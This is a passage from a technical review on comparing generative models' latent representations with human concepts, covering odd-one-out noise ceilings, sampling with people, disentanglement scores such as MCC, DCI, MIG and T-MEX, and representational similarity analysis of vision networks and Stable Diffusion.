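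To estimate the ceiling, researchers ask many people about the same triplets and average the share of answers that match the most common one. Zheng, Baker and colleagues obtained a ceiling of 67.3 per cent from 614 triplets with at least 20 answers each. Their embedding scored 63.7 per cent, about 0.89 of the way from chance to the ceiling. For the larger data set, Hebart and colleagues report a score of 64.13 per cent and ceilings of 67.67 and 68.74 per cent, which puts the embedding 0.87 to 0.90 of the way.

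This procedure makes the ceiling slightly too high, because the most common answer in a sample depends partly on chance. If only three people answered each triplet and all guessed at random, the most common answer would receive 63 per cent of the choices on average, although the true ceiling would be 33.3 per cent. With 20 or more answers, the error is much smaller.

A ceiling based on agreement between people also applies only to models that give the same answer for everyone. Hebart and colleagues showed some participants the same triplet twice and estimated a ceiling of 86.34 per cent for predicting a person's choice from that person's own answers. This is an upper limit, because only 16 to 20 triplets separated the two showings and people may have remembered what they chose. Measured against this ceiling, the same embedding covers only 0.58 of the distance from chance, so although it captures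 most of what people's choices have in common, it captures much less of what any one person would choose.

### Letting people steer a generator

These methods start with a fixed set of pictures. Others instead let people's choices guide a generator until it produces what they have in mind. In reverse correlation, people see two pictures with random variations and choose the one that looks more like, say, a car. Subtracting the average of the rejected variations from the average of the chosen ones gives a template of a car. This takes a great many trials because most random pictures don't look like anything in particular, and it produces only one template even if someone has both vans and sports cars in mind.

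Markov chain Monte Carlo with people uses each answer to choose the next picture. The participant sees the current picture $x$ and a nearby alternative $x'$, and picks the better example of a car. The chosen picture becomes the current one. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$ under the person's concept, the method assumes that people choose the alternative with probability $\pi(x')/(\pi(x) + \pi(x'))$. In a long chain that visits pictures in proportion to $\pi$, moves from $x$ to $x'$ then occur at a rate proportional to

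$$\pi(x) \cdot \frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x) + \pi(x')},$$

provided the program proposes moves in both directions equally often. Swapping $x$ and $x'$ doesn't change this expression, so moves in the two directions balance and the proportions stay as they are. After enough choices, the pictures in the chain are therefore samples from the concept.

Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, did this in the latent space of a GAN trained on 1.2 million photographs. The program usually changed the latents slightly, so that people could refine a picture, and sometimes a lot, so that they could move away from it. Each of 650 participants made 64 choices and continued the chains where the previous person had stopped, which produced 41,600 samples for ten categories, including bottles, birds and landscapes. The researchers then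 used the samples to classify about 500 real photographs per category, choosing among five categories each time. The better of two decision rules was correct on 38 per cent of photographs for one group of categories and 42 per cent for the other. Reverse correlation with the same number of trials reached 30 and 26 per cent, and chance was 20 per cent.

The samples clearly carried information about the categories, but these scores are far below what people would achieve. One of the two rules classified only 1 per cent of the fish photographs as fish. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that the chains may not have explored the concepts fully and that the generator may lack some of the necessary features. Missing features are a particular problem when testing the same generator, because anything it cannot produce will also be missing from the measured human concept.

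Gibbs sampling with people replaces the two pictures with a slider. Moving it changes one latent while the others stay fixed, and the participant stops where the picture best fits the word. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods on colours for eight words, including "lavender" and "eggshell". New participants rated the colours from sliders higher, and higher still when the program averaged ten people's settings before moving to the next step. Harrison and colleagues also used sliders in StyleGAN's latent space. A slider works best if the latents are disentangled, since otherwise there may be no good place to stop.

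The spread of the samples is harder to interpret than their centre. Under the assumptions of Harrison and colleagues, both methods sample from $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the concept's distribution and $\gamma$ is larger when people judge more consistently. If $\gamma = 2$, a colour twice as probable as another appears four times as often. A narrow set of samples can therefore result from consistent judgments or from a narrow concept. These procedures also work on models that produce only text. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) used them to collect colours from both people and GPT-4, which filled in the missing number of a colour code.

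### Pictures made from human dimensions

Another approach builds the human dimensions into the generator's input. In *CoCoG* (2024), Wei, Zou and colleagues trained a network to predict any picture's values on 42 concept dimensions from its CLIP embedding, a description produced by a model that learned to match images with captions. The best version predicted 64.07 per cent of THINGS choices, compared with 63.27 per cent for *VICE* (2022), a successor to SPoSE, and a ceiling of 67.22 per cent. The network also works for objects outside the original set, though accuracy fell to 59.55 per cent on objects held out of training. To generate images, Wei and colleagues used a simpler version of the network that predicted 61.90 per cent of choices. A diffusion model turns the 42 values back into a CLIP embedding, and an existing image generator draws a picture from that embedding.

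An experimenter can now raise the "colourful" or "plant" dimension in a picture and see whether people group it differently. This would be much stronger evidence than a correlation, because it would test whether the dimension affects people's choices. Wei and colleagues write that CoCoG can manipulate human similarity judgments, and they show pictures that change smoothly between two reference images. But they did no experiments with new participants. Their own model predicted the effect on judgments, and they used the same model to check whether the generated pictures had the intended values. Raising "plant" might also change the background or the lighting, and people might respond to that. *CoCoG-2* (Wei, Zou and colleagues, 2024) offers a more flexible way to make such pictures for similarity experiments.

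### Whose concepts, and in what context

Researchers still use the THINGS dimensions as a standard for models, for example in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), so it matters whose concepts these are. The list of objects follows American English, and the participants were paid online workers. Harrison and colleagues warn against expecting even their results for simple colour words to hold worldwide, because cultures name colours differently.

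The THINGS choices also reveal little about expertise. A birdwatcher differs from a novice mainly in how they tell birds apart, and random triplets rarely test this. For a category of 60 objects, only about one random triplet in 31,000 comes entirely from that category, or roughly 150 of the 4.70 million choices. Someone testing a model of bird photographs or medical scans would need to show people triplets from within that field and keep experts' answers separate from novices'.

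Instructions and context can change the answers of a single person too. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, different groups judged the same 190 THINGS objects by how they look, what they are, or where they occur together. With an open instruction, each participant chooses among such criteria, and the choice may change from one triplet to the next. Hebart and colleagues compute a single similarity for two objects by averaging over all 1,852 possible third objects, so the result doesn't describe any particular context. The photograph also matters, because the embedding used only one per object. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* points out that the values for "apple" might come from a red apple even when the picture in a later experiment shows a green one.

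People in the same context can also disagree for good reasons. MPI CBS's *From fluffy to valuable* (2020) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from a koala, a doormat and a pretzel. Some people choose the koala because it is alive, some the pretzel because the other two are fluffy, and some the doormat because it is inorganic. SPoSE pools all participants and treats whatever it cannot predict as chance, so it does not separate these differences from slips of attention.

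Averaging is harmless if people share a concept and differ only by such slips, but if they use different concepts, the average may not describe anyone. Suppose participants judge the similarity of a small heart, a large heart, a small square and a large square. Half judge only by size and half only by shape, giving 1 to pairs that match and 0 to the rest. The average is then 0.5 for pairs that share either property and 0 for pairs that share neither, as if one person had given size and shape equal weight, though no participant did. Across the six pairs, each participant's judgments correlate at $-0.5$ with those of anyone in the other half and at only 0.5 with the average. A model that reproduced the average perfectly would therefore correlate at only 0.5 with each participant.

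Averaging can also blur a sharp boundary. Suppose three people judge six sizes, and one calls the smallest two "small", another the smallest three and the third the smallest four. As size increases, the share who say "small" falls from 100 per cent to 67, 33 and then 0. A model with a gradual concept of "small" would match these figures better than a model with a sharp boundary, even though each person has a sharp one. Studies often publish only the average. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, for example, merges 16 people's judgments of 92 pictures into one table. Testers need repeated answers from the same people to find out whether an average combines different concepts. If people agree with themselves much more than with one another, the differences between them are unlikely to be slips, and it makes sense to look for groups before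 averaging.

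## Scoring latents against labelled factors

The most common way to compare latents with concepts is to label a set of items and check which latents vary with which labels. For the shapes model, a tester might choose size and horizontal position as the factors and label pictures that were not used in training. The tester encodes the pictures and builds a table with a row for each latent and a column for each factor. Each entry measures how closely that latent and factor are related, and the tester then reduces the table to a single score. Repeating the calculation with random numbers in place of the latents gives a null baseline.

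Locatello and colleagues point out that many published scores follow this recipe. These scores often summarise the table by comparing the largest entry in a row or column with the second largest. Some other scores require the experimenter to fix one factor across a batch of pictures, for example by making every shape small. A classifier then predicts from the latents which factor was fixed. Fixing a factor is easy when a program draws the pictures but usually impossible with photographs, so we will concentrate on scores that need only labels.

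### Four scores

The mutual information gap (MIG) starts from the information that a latent $z_j$ shares with a factor $v_k$. Their mutual information $I(z_j; v_k)$ is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. It cannot exceed the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, which is 2 bits for a factor with four equally common values. For each factor, let $z_{(1)}$ be the latent that shares the most information with it and $z_{(2)}$ the runner-up. With $d$ factors,

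$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{I(z_{(1)}; v_k) - I(z_{(2)}; v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

If size has an entropy of 2 bits and shares 1.5 bits with its most informative latent and 0.5 bits with the second most informative, its mutual information gap is $(1.5 - 0.5)/2 = 0.5$. A high mutual information gap (MIG) score means that each factor shares much more information with one latent than with any other, but that latent may also encode other factors. Suppose one latent takes 16 values, one for each combination of four sizes and four positions, and the other latents encode nothing. The gap is then 1 for both factors, even though a change in this latent can alter both.

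DCI disentanglement would catch this. The abbreviation stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that come from the same probes. The tester trains a probe to predict each factor from all the latents and records how important each latent was. For a linear probe, the importance $R_{ij}$ of latent $i$ for factor $j$ can be the size of the coefficient. Dividing each row by its sum gives proportions $p_{ij}$, and the score measures how concentrated they are:

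$$D_i = 1 + \frac{\sum_j p_{ij} \log p_{ij}}{\log d}, \qquad D = \sum_i w_i D_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of all importance that belongs to latent $i$. A latent with the row (0.9, 0.1) has $D_i \approx 0.53$, and one with the row (0.5, 0.5) has $D_i = 0$. If the two have equal weight, $D$ is about 0.27. Completeness applies the same idea to the columns and measures whether each factor depends on few latents. For this table, it is about 0.15. Informativeness measures how well the probes predict the factors.

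The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) gives each factor its own latent and averages the correlations:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big|\text{Corr}(v_i, z_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

Here $\pi$ assigns a different latent to each factor, and the maximum is over these assignments. A perfect score requires each latent to be a rescaled copy of its factor under ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but only to preserve the factor's order under rank (Spearman) correlation.

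Probe $R^2$ ignores which latent does what. A probe, usually linear, predicts the factor from all the latents, and on items that it was not trained on we compute

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (v_t - \hat v_t)^2}{\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2},$$

where $\hat v_t$ is the prediction for item $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average label. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Testers usually average $R^2$ over the factors.

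We can score the two mixed latents from earlier, $w_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $w_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt 2$, using $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the labels for size and position. A linear probe recovers size exactly as $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt 2$ and position as $(w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt 2$, so $R^2$ is 1. Every correlation between a latent and a factor is $1/\sqrt 2$ in absolute value, so the MCC is about 0.71. Each latent has half a bit of mutual information with each factor, so the MIG is 0. Each latent is equally important for predicting both factors, so DCI disentanglement is 0.

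| Score | What it measures | Separate latents | Mixed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe $R^2$ | whether a simple probe can read the factors from all latents together | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | whether each factor has its own latent that rises and falls with it | 1 | 0.71 |
| MIG | whether one latent carries much more about a factor than any other | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | whether each latent matters for only one factor | 1 | 0 |

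All four scores for the mixed latents are correct, since they measure different things. The MCC is the easiest to misread, because 0.71 is the lowest score a rotation of two independent, equally variable latents can get, yet it looks like a fairly good match.

### Testing the scores themselves

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested when such scores mislead by applying them to latents whose relation to the factors was known. It computed the latents from the factors with chosen formulas instead of training models, so bad training cannot explain a wrong score. One constructed encoder rescales each factor, another stretches it, a third mixes factors linearly, and others drop factors, duplicate them or spread each over several latents. The last returns random numbers. Most tests used five factors, 1,000 items and five random seeds.

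They propose that a good score should have four properties. It should depend on the encoder and not on correlations between the factors. It should be perfect if the latents recover everything that can vary independently, and lower if anything is missing. It should not change when the encoder has surplus latents, and it should be near zero for random codes. None of the scores they tested has all four. This matters most for the MCC, because 25 of the 62 related papers they reviewed used it, compared with nine for $R^2$ and two for DCI.

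### Correlated factors

In natural pictures, size and position are often correlated, for example because nearby objects look larger and appear lower in the frame. Suppose one latent is $z_1 + \varepsilon z_2$ and the other $\varepsilon z_1 + z_2$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and that size and position have correlation $\rho$. From the formulas of Joshi and colleagues, the MCC of this pair is

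$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the MCC is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 for factors with correlation $\rho = 0.9$, although the encoder is the same. As $\rho$ approaches 1 or $-1$, the MCC approaches 1. In reported experiments, mixed latents scored as high as 0.97.

Joshi and colleagues state this limit for linear mixtures in general, but our rotated latents are an exception. At $\rho = 0.9$, size and position mostly rise and fall together, so their sum $w_1$ correlates strongly with both, while their difference $w_2$ doesn't correlate strongly with either. The MCC drops from 0.71 to 0.60, so correlation between factors can lower the score as well as raise it.

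DCI disentanglement has a different problem. It was close to zero for nearly all the linear mixtures the paper tested, which makes it hard to tell mixed latents from useless ones. The paper counts this as a false negative because the latents still hold all the information. But a low score is correct if the goal is a single latent for size. The paper also measures the strength of mixing by the condition number, which compares how much a matrix stretches space in different directions, and treats a value of 1 as no mixing. Our 45-degree rotation has a condition number of 1 but mixes the factors completely, so the condition number is not a reliable measure of entanglement.

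$R^2$ does not change with the correlation between factors if the latents hold all the factors, but it can be high for a factor that a latent doesn't represent. If large shapes tend to be on the right, a probe can predict position from a latent that tracks only size. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* with three causally related variables. A latent that tracked only the first had an $R^2$ of 0.998 for it, but also 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two. When they deliberately mixed the other two variables into the latent, these values fell to 0.54 and 0.66, which wrongly suggests that the latent represented those variables less than before.

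Their alternative treats each latent as a measuring instrument. The tester first draws up a table of which factors each latent should measure. A statistical test then checks whether each latent is still related to each factor when all the other factors are held constant. Among shapes of the same size, a pure size latent does not vary with position, however strongly size and position are correlated overall, whereas $w_1$ still does. The score, T-MEX, is the number of cells where the test result differs from the table, so lower is better. If we expected $w_1$ to measure only size and $w_2$ only position, we should find two wrong cells out of four.

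In the experiment with three variables, T-MEX averaged 0.12 for the clean latent and 2.00 for the contaminated one. Even a perfect latent can score above 0, because each test can give a false alarm. With two cells that should show no relation and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, false alarms add 0.1 to the score on average.

To check whether the score predicts anything useful, Yao and colleagues also used the latents to estimate the effect of one variable on another while controlling for a common cause. The estimates were more biased when T-MEX was high. How closely a latent must match a factor depends on how it will be used. A latent that stretches the common cause's scale can still be good enough to control for it, but if the latent stands in for the outcome, stretching changes the size of the estimated effect.

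The paper's claim that the MCC would be 1 for any pair of linearly mixed latents is too strong. The rotated pair scores 0.71, and the formula above reaches 1 only at extreme correlations. T-MEX also has drawbacks. It needs labels for every relevant factor and a test that works well with the available data, and running many tests on the same items calls for a multiple-comparisons correction.

### Missing factors

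A model may represent some factors perfectly and ignore the rest. Joshi and colleagues started with a representation of ten independent factors and removed them one at a time. Their MCC stayed at 1 even when only one factor was left, because they averaged only over the factors that had a latent. The formula given earlier divides by the total number of factors, so it would give 0.1 for that last factor alone if unmatched factors count as zero. $R^2$ would also be about 0.1, because the probe cannot predict the other nine.

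The paper is inconsistent about DCI disentanglement. According to its opening summary and a proof in the appendix, the score stays at 1 when nine of ten factors are missing, but in the experiments it declines steadily. Either can happen, depending on how the probe measures importance. Suppose there is only one latent, and it encodes size but not position. If the importance for position is 0, the latent's row of importances is (1, 0) and the score is 1. But common tree-based probes rescale the importances for each factor to sum to 1, even if they can't predict the factor at all. The row is then (1, 1) and the score is 0. This may explain the discrepancy, though the paper does not discuss it. Also reporting $R^2$ for each factor separately can avoid this ambiguity.

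It can be harder to decide whether anything is missing in the first place. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with a resistor, in which instruments record temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Two laws connect these quantities:

$$R = R_0\big(1 + \alpha(T - T_0)\big), \qquad V = IR.$$

If the resistance is 100 ohms at 20 degrees and $\alpha$ is 0.004 per degree, the resistance at 45 degrees is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes requires 11 volts. Temperature and current determine resistance and voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A model with one latent for temperature and one for current loses no information. But a tester who lists all four quantities as factors would find no latent for voltage, and the MCC could not reach 1 if unmatched factors count as zero. The same model would get a perfect score if the tester listed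 only temperature and current.

Neither list is wrong. An engineer may think in terms of voltage, while someone about to touch the resistor may think in terms of heat. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task, and that nobody can determine it from the representation. The same problem arises for the shapes if the list includes both width and area.

$R^2$ and DCI disentanglement stayed close to 1 when the dropped factor was the cube of one that remained, because a nonlinear probe could recover it. But when the dropped factor depended on two others, as voltage does, both scores fell as if information had been lost. The probes in these tests didn't learn that relationship, though more data or a more flexible probe might help. Redundant factors can also lower the score of a perfect encoder. If the list contains a factor and its cube, each of the two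 latents predicts both, and a nonlinear probe may divide the importance between them. The conditional tests in T-MEX don't solve this problem, since resistance cannot vary once temperature is fixed.

### Surplus latents

Models usually have more latents than there are labelled factors, and sometimes several latents together encode one factor. For example, the sine and cosine latents of the shapes model together determine the rotation angle exactly. But if angles are spread evenly over a full turn, the sine's absolute correlation with the angle is only 0.78, and the cosine's is 0. This factor therefore scores 0.78 in the MCC, and a linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.61. Both scores are low because they treat the angle as linear when it is circular. Using the sine and cosine of the true angle as the labels would raise both to 1.

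When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of latents per factor in codes of this kind from two to ten, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to about 0.65, although the factors remained fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, as it should, since each latent encoded only one factor. But when all the latents were linear mixtures of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, possibly because a few of the many random mixtures happen to lie close to a single factor and the probe relies on those.

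The paper is again inconsistent about $R^2$. Its opening summary calls $R^2$ robust to surplus latents, but its final comparison marks it as failing, and $R^2$ fell sharply for a set of latents built from nonlinear functions of the factors. The only surplus latents that left the MCC, $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement all unchanged were rescaled copies of single factors. Even these would reduce the MIG to zero for the copied factor, because the MIG measures the gap between the two best latents for each factor, and two copies would be equally good.

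### What random codes score

The MCC looks for the best latent for each factor, so some of the correlations it finds will be due to chance. Over $n$ items, the correlation between a factor and random numbers varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. The largest of $m$ such correlations is typically around

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}.$$

Joshi and colleagues derive this as a lower bound for the MCC of random codes, but it holds only up to a constant and with many more latents than factors. In their experiments, with as many latents as factors and half as many latents as items, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83, while the bound they compared it with was 0.48. With as many latents as items, the MCC reached about 0.95.

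The figure of 0.83 should be treated with some caution. A bound of 0.48 at this ratio corresponds to ten latents and 20 items. With 20 items, the largest of ten chance correlations averages about 0.42, so the average MCC can't be higher than that. Joshi and colleagues may have computed the 0.83 on fewer than 20 items, such as the held-out fifth they used for other scores.

They also advise distrusting the MCC whenever there is more than one latent for every ten items. But the bound depends on $n$ and the logarithm of $m$, not just on their ratio. A language model with 4,096 activations per layer, tested on 400 items, has about ten times as many latents as items, and the formula gives about 0.20. With ten latents and 20 items, the ratio is much lower, but the formula gives 0.48. Computing the baseline for the actual numbers of latents, items and factors is safer than applying a cutoff.

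A simple way to estimate the score expected by chance is to pair each picture's latents with the labels of a different, randomly chosen picture and repeat the whole calculation many times. This shuffling keeps any correlations among the latents, which replacing them with random numbers would not. Comparing the trained encoder with an untrained one shows how much training has added. The untrained encoder's latents still depend on the picture, so a probe may predict size from them quite well.

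Random codes scored close to zero on $R^2$ in all conditions, because predictions based on chance patterns fail on held-out items. DCI disentanglement was somewhat inflated when there were few items per latent, because a probe may pick a latent that predicts one factor by accident, and that latent then counts as specialised. In most tests with real factor information, the MCC stabilised by 100 items, while DCI disentanglement needed 500 or more. With only 50 items, $R^2$ varied widely from seed to seed if the latents were nonlinear functions of the factors.

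### When the factors are not people's concepts

These scores compare latents with the labels the tester supplies. If those labels are the factors a drawing program used to generate the images, they may not match the distinctions people make, and this mismatch can change which model scores best.

Suppose the program draws four equally common sizes, but people only distinguish the two smaller sizes from the two larger. A latent that encodes only this distinction shares 1 bit of information with the program's size factor, which has an entropy of 2 bits. If no other latent carries information about size, the MIG is 0.5. The MIG would be 1 if it were measured against people's distinction, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Scored on the program's factor, a model that matches people exactly would therefore score lower than one whose latent tracks all four sizes.

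The list of labelled factors can also omit a concept that people use. Someone might notice how far a shape is from the centre of the picture, which depends on both its horizontal and vertical positions. A latent for this distance would be equally related to both factors, so DCI disentanglement would count it as a mixture of the two. The tester might then discard a latent that a viewer could easily name.

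Replacing the program's factors with people's labels solves these problems but creates others. People's ratings of size and weight, for instance, are bound to be correlated, since large objects tend to be heavy. The failures that occur under correlated factors therefore become normal. The labels are also noisy. If 80 per cent of the variance in the average ratings reflects real differences between items, even a latent that matches the concept perfectly can only reach an $R^2$ of 0.8. This limit is equivalent to the noise ceiling for odd-one-out choices.

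Having another model write the labels is cheaper than having people do it. In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to find and label factors in videos of people talking. GPT-4o proposed six factors, including hair colour and lighting, and the researchers added five more. On 100 videos, its labels agreed with human labels every time for sex and 99 per cent of the time for glasses, but only 65 per cent for age group and 63 per cent for shirt colour. On two synthetic data sets, the tested models ranked in almost the same order with GPT-4o's labels as with the true labels. This supports using GPT-4o's labels to compare models, but it is little evidence that the factors are the ones viewers attend to. A model might also score highly because it shares distinctions with the labelling model that people don't make, so people should check at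 least a sample of the labels for each factor.

### Latents for sequences

Video and sound need a slightly different procedure, because some factors stay constant, such as a person's hair colour, while others change over time, such as their movement. A factor may also occupy many latents. Barami and colleagues therefore score groups of latents. To find the group for each factor, their software either trains a classifier to predict the factor and checks which latents the classifier uses, or swaps some latents between two sequences, decodes the results and checks which factors change. Since both methods use the labels, it is best to choose the groups on one set of items and score them on another.

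They also test what the decoder does with each group of latents. In one test, they keep the latents for a single factor, replace all the others and have a classifier label the decoded sequence. Ideally, the classifier always recognises the factor they kept and does no better than chance on the others. Chance depends on how many values a factor can take, so each factor has its own baseline.

Barami and colleagues report ten scores as well as their average. On short animations of cartoon characters, the model SKD scored 0.97 for swapping appearance and movement between two characters, but only 0.30 for DCI disentanglement. It could separate what changes over time from what doesn't, but it separated individual factors, such as hair and clothing, poorly. Its average over all ten scores was 0.75, which doesn't show this difference.

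### Choosing a score

The choice depends mainly on what the tester wants to claim and how the factors are related.

| Situation | Score | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, one latent expected for each | MCC or DCI disentanglement | $R^2$ for each factor, to reveal missing ones |
| Correlated factors, claim that the information is present | $R^2$ on held-out items | type of probe and correlations between factors |
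| Correlated factors, claim that each latent tracks one factor | T-MEX | expected table, false-alarm rate and number of items |
| Factor spread over several latents | DCI disentanglement for groups | how the tester chose the groups |
| Many more latents than factors | several scores together | the same scores for equally many mixed latents |
| Factors that may determine one another | $R^2$ for each factor | results for other reasonable lists of factors |

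Every score should also come with its null baseline, the number of items and latents, and the source of the labels, with a measure of agreement if they come from people. Scores for trained models should include the spread over random seeds, because the choice of seed had a large effect in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues. The full table of latents and factors is also worth publishing, because it shows which latents produced the score. For the mixed size and position latents, a tester with 1,000 pictures would report an $R^2$ of 1, an MCC of 0.71 against a null baseline of about 0.03, and a DCI disentanglement of 0. These numbers show that the model has kept both properties but that neither has its own latent.

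## Comparing how models and people arrange concepts

Scoring a model against labelled factors depends on someone choosing the right factors. A tester can avoid that choice by asking people how similar pairs of items are and checking whether the model's representations of those items are similar to the same degree. People can judge that a robin is closer to a chicken than to a dog even if they can't explain why. This approach suits large models, which have too many latents to label one by one.

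### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two tables of pairwise differences, one from people and one from a model. Suppose the items are a robin, a chicken, a dog and a hammer. People rate how different each pair is, or arrange the pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together, and the tester averages their answers. The tester then gives the same pictures to the model, records the latents or the activations of one layer, and computes the distance between each pair of representations. Four items make six pairs, so each table holds six distinct values. The tester ranks the pairs in each table from most to least similar and correlates the two rankings.

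| Pair | Rank for people | Rank for the model |
|---|---|---|
| robin, chicken | 1 | 2 |
| chicken, dog | 2 | 1 |
| robin, dog | 3 | 3 |
| dog, hammer | 4 | 4 |
| chicken, hammer | 5 | 6 |
| robin, hammer | 6 | 5 |

Four of the ranks differ by 1, so the sum of the squared differences $d_i^2$ is 4. With $n = 6$ pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{210} \approx 0.89.$$

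Ranks are safer than raw values here, because there is no reason to expect a model's distances to be proportional to people's ratings.

A correlation of 0.89 from four items is weaker evidence than it looks. The six pairs are not independent, since each item appears in three of them, so the null baseline should come from shuffling the names of the items in one table. Two of the 24 possible orders give 0.89, the original and one that moves every animal to another animal's place, so a correlation this high has a one in twelve chance of arising by accident. All six orders that leave the hammer in place score at least 0.54. Most of the correlation comes from the model separating the hammer from the animals, and for the three animals alone it is only 0.5. Studies with hundreds of items have far more pairs, but large differences between categories can still hide disagreement within them.

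### Odd-one-out accuracy

A tester can also put the model through the odd-one-out task. For three items with representations $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the usual measure is the cosine similarity of each pair,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}.$$

For each set of three items, the two most similar form a pair, and the third is the model's choice of odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of human choices that the model's choices match.

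The four items above form four triplets. If the cosine similarities follow the model's ranking in the table, the model picks the hammer whenever it is present, as people do. For the three animals, people pick the dog and the model picks the robin, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. The disagreement over whether the robin or the chicken is further from the hammer does not affect this score, because only the closest pair in each triplet determines the choice.

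On the THINGS data, guessing gives 33.3 per cent and the noise ceiling is about 67.

### What a matching arrangement leaves open

Rotating or flipping latents changes neither distances nor cosine similarities, so both tests give the mixed latents $w_1$ and $w_2$ the same score as the separate ones. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't show that any single latent matches a human concept.

A model can also fail these tests when each of its latents tracks a single property. For example, a model with one latent for size and another for position might place a small shape on the left at (0, 0), a small one on the right at (0, 1) and a large one on the left at (1.5, 0). The two small shapes are closest in straight-line distance, so the large one is the odd one out. Doubling the position latent makes the two shapes on the left closest, so the small shape on the right becomes the odd one out. This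 changes only the relative weight of the two properties, so each latent still tracks one property and every score against labelled factors would still be perfect.

### Fitting the model to people first

Because a model may have the right distinctions with the wrong weights, researchers often adjust its representation to human data before comparing. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, multiply each representation $x_i$ by a matrix $W$ and use $(Wx_i)\cdot(Wx_j)$ as the similarity of two items. They predict the probability of each human choice with the same formula that SPoSE uses, and find the matrix that minimises

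$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{choices}} \log P(\text{observed pair}) + \lambda \|W\|^2.$$

The second term discourages large adjustments. In the example with the doubled position latent, a suitable $W$ would simply halve it again.

But $W$ can also combine latents and suppress most of them. With 1,000 activations per picture, it has a million entries, whereas THINGS has only 1,854 objects. A good fit on the objects used to fit $W$ is therefore weak evidence about the model. Holding out some triplets isn't enough, because every object appears in many triplets and the fitting may already have determined where each one goes. Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the objects into two sets, so that the test triplets contained only new objects.

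They also applied the fitted matrix to two other sets of human judgments, covering 118 and 144 images. In each, 20 people had arranged pictures on a screen instead of picking the odd one out. Agreement rose substantially in both sets without any further fitting, which is good evidence that the matrix drew on something general in the networks and was not just fitted to one set of answers. A useful further check is to repeat the fit with an untrained network, or with each picture's representation assigned to a different object. If these controls do nearly as well, most of the structure comes from the fitting.

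Even a linear map that passes every check shows only that the information is present in a form the map can use. The map's weights are fitted to people's judgments, and the model itself may give the same information much less influence. The fitted map also doesn't identify concepts, because a rotated version would fit people's choices equally well. It is best to report accuracy both before fitting, which describes the model's own arrangement, and after fitting, which describes how well that arrangement can be adjusted to match people's judgments.

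### Results from internal activations

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested a wide range of vision networks, most of which recognise images rather than generate them, so their results are mainly a reference point for generative models. Networks that recognised images more accurately did not generally have more human-like similarities. The correlation between a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, and its odd-one-out accuracy before fitting was only 0.099. The number of parameters and the architecture made little difference, while the training data and objective mattered much more.

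After fitting, the best networks reached 60 to 61.5 per cent, which is 0.79 to 0.83 of the way from chance to the noise ceiling of 67.2 per cent. Most of these networks were trained on images with captions, though one was a very large classifier. VICE, an embedding learned directly from human choices, gets about 0.90 of the way. The caption data sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but their size had little effect on the result, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the gap.

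Agreement also varied by concept. When the triplets were grouped by the human dimension that best explained why two objects belonged together, networks did well on food and animals but poorly on sports equipment and royal objects, although networks trained on captions did much better than the others on sports equipment. Average agreement can therefore hide concepts that a model hardly represents.

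Image generators have done worse. In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They added noise to the THINGS photographs, passed them through the denoising network and recorded the activations after each block. Without text or fitting, the best blocks scored 45.3 per cent in version 1.5, 45.5 in the Turbo version and 43.3 in version 2.1. These scores are 0.29 to 0.36 of the way from chance to the ceiling, roughly the same as for networks trained only on ImageNet, although Stable Diffusion was trained on far more pictures.

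The denoising network first shrinks the picture and then enlarges it. The second enlarging block was more human-like than the network's narrowest layer, h-space, or any other block. A linear map also recovered most human dimensions best from that block, though red, green and yellow were easier to recover from shallower ones. Haas and colleagues were able to add a smile to a face through h-space, but Linhardt and colleagues suspect that concepts are harder to extract from Stable Diffusion because it learned from much more varied pictures. The two experiments also test different things, because adding a direction can produce a smile even if the distances between objects don't match people's judgments.

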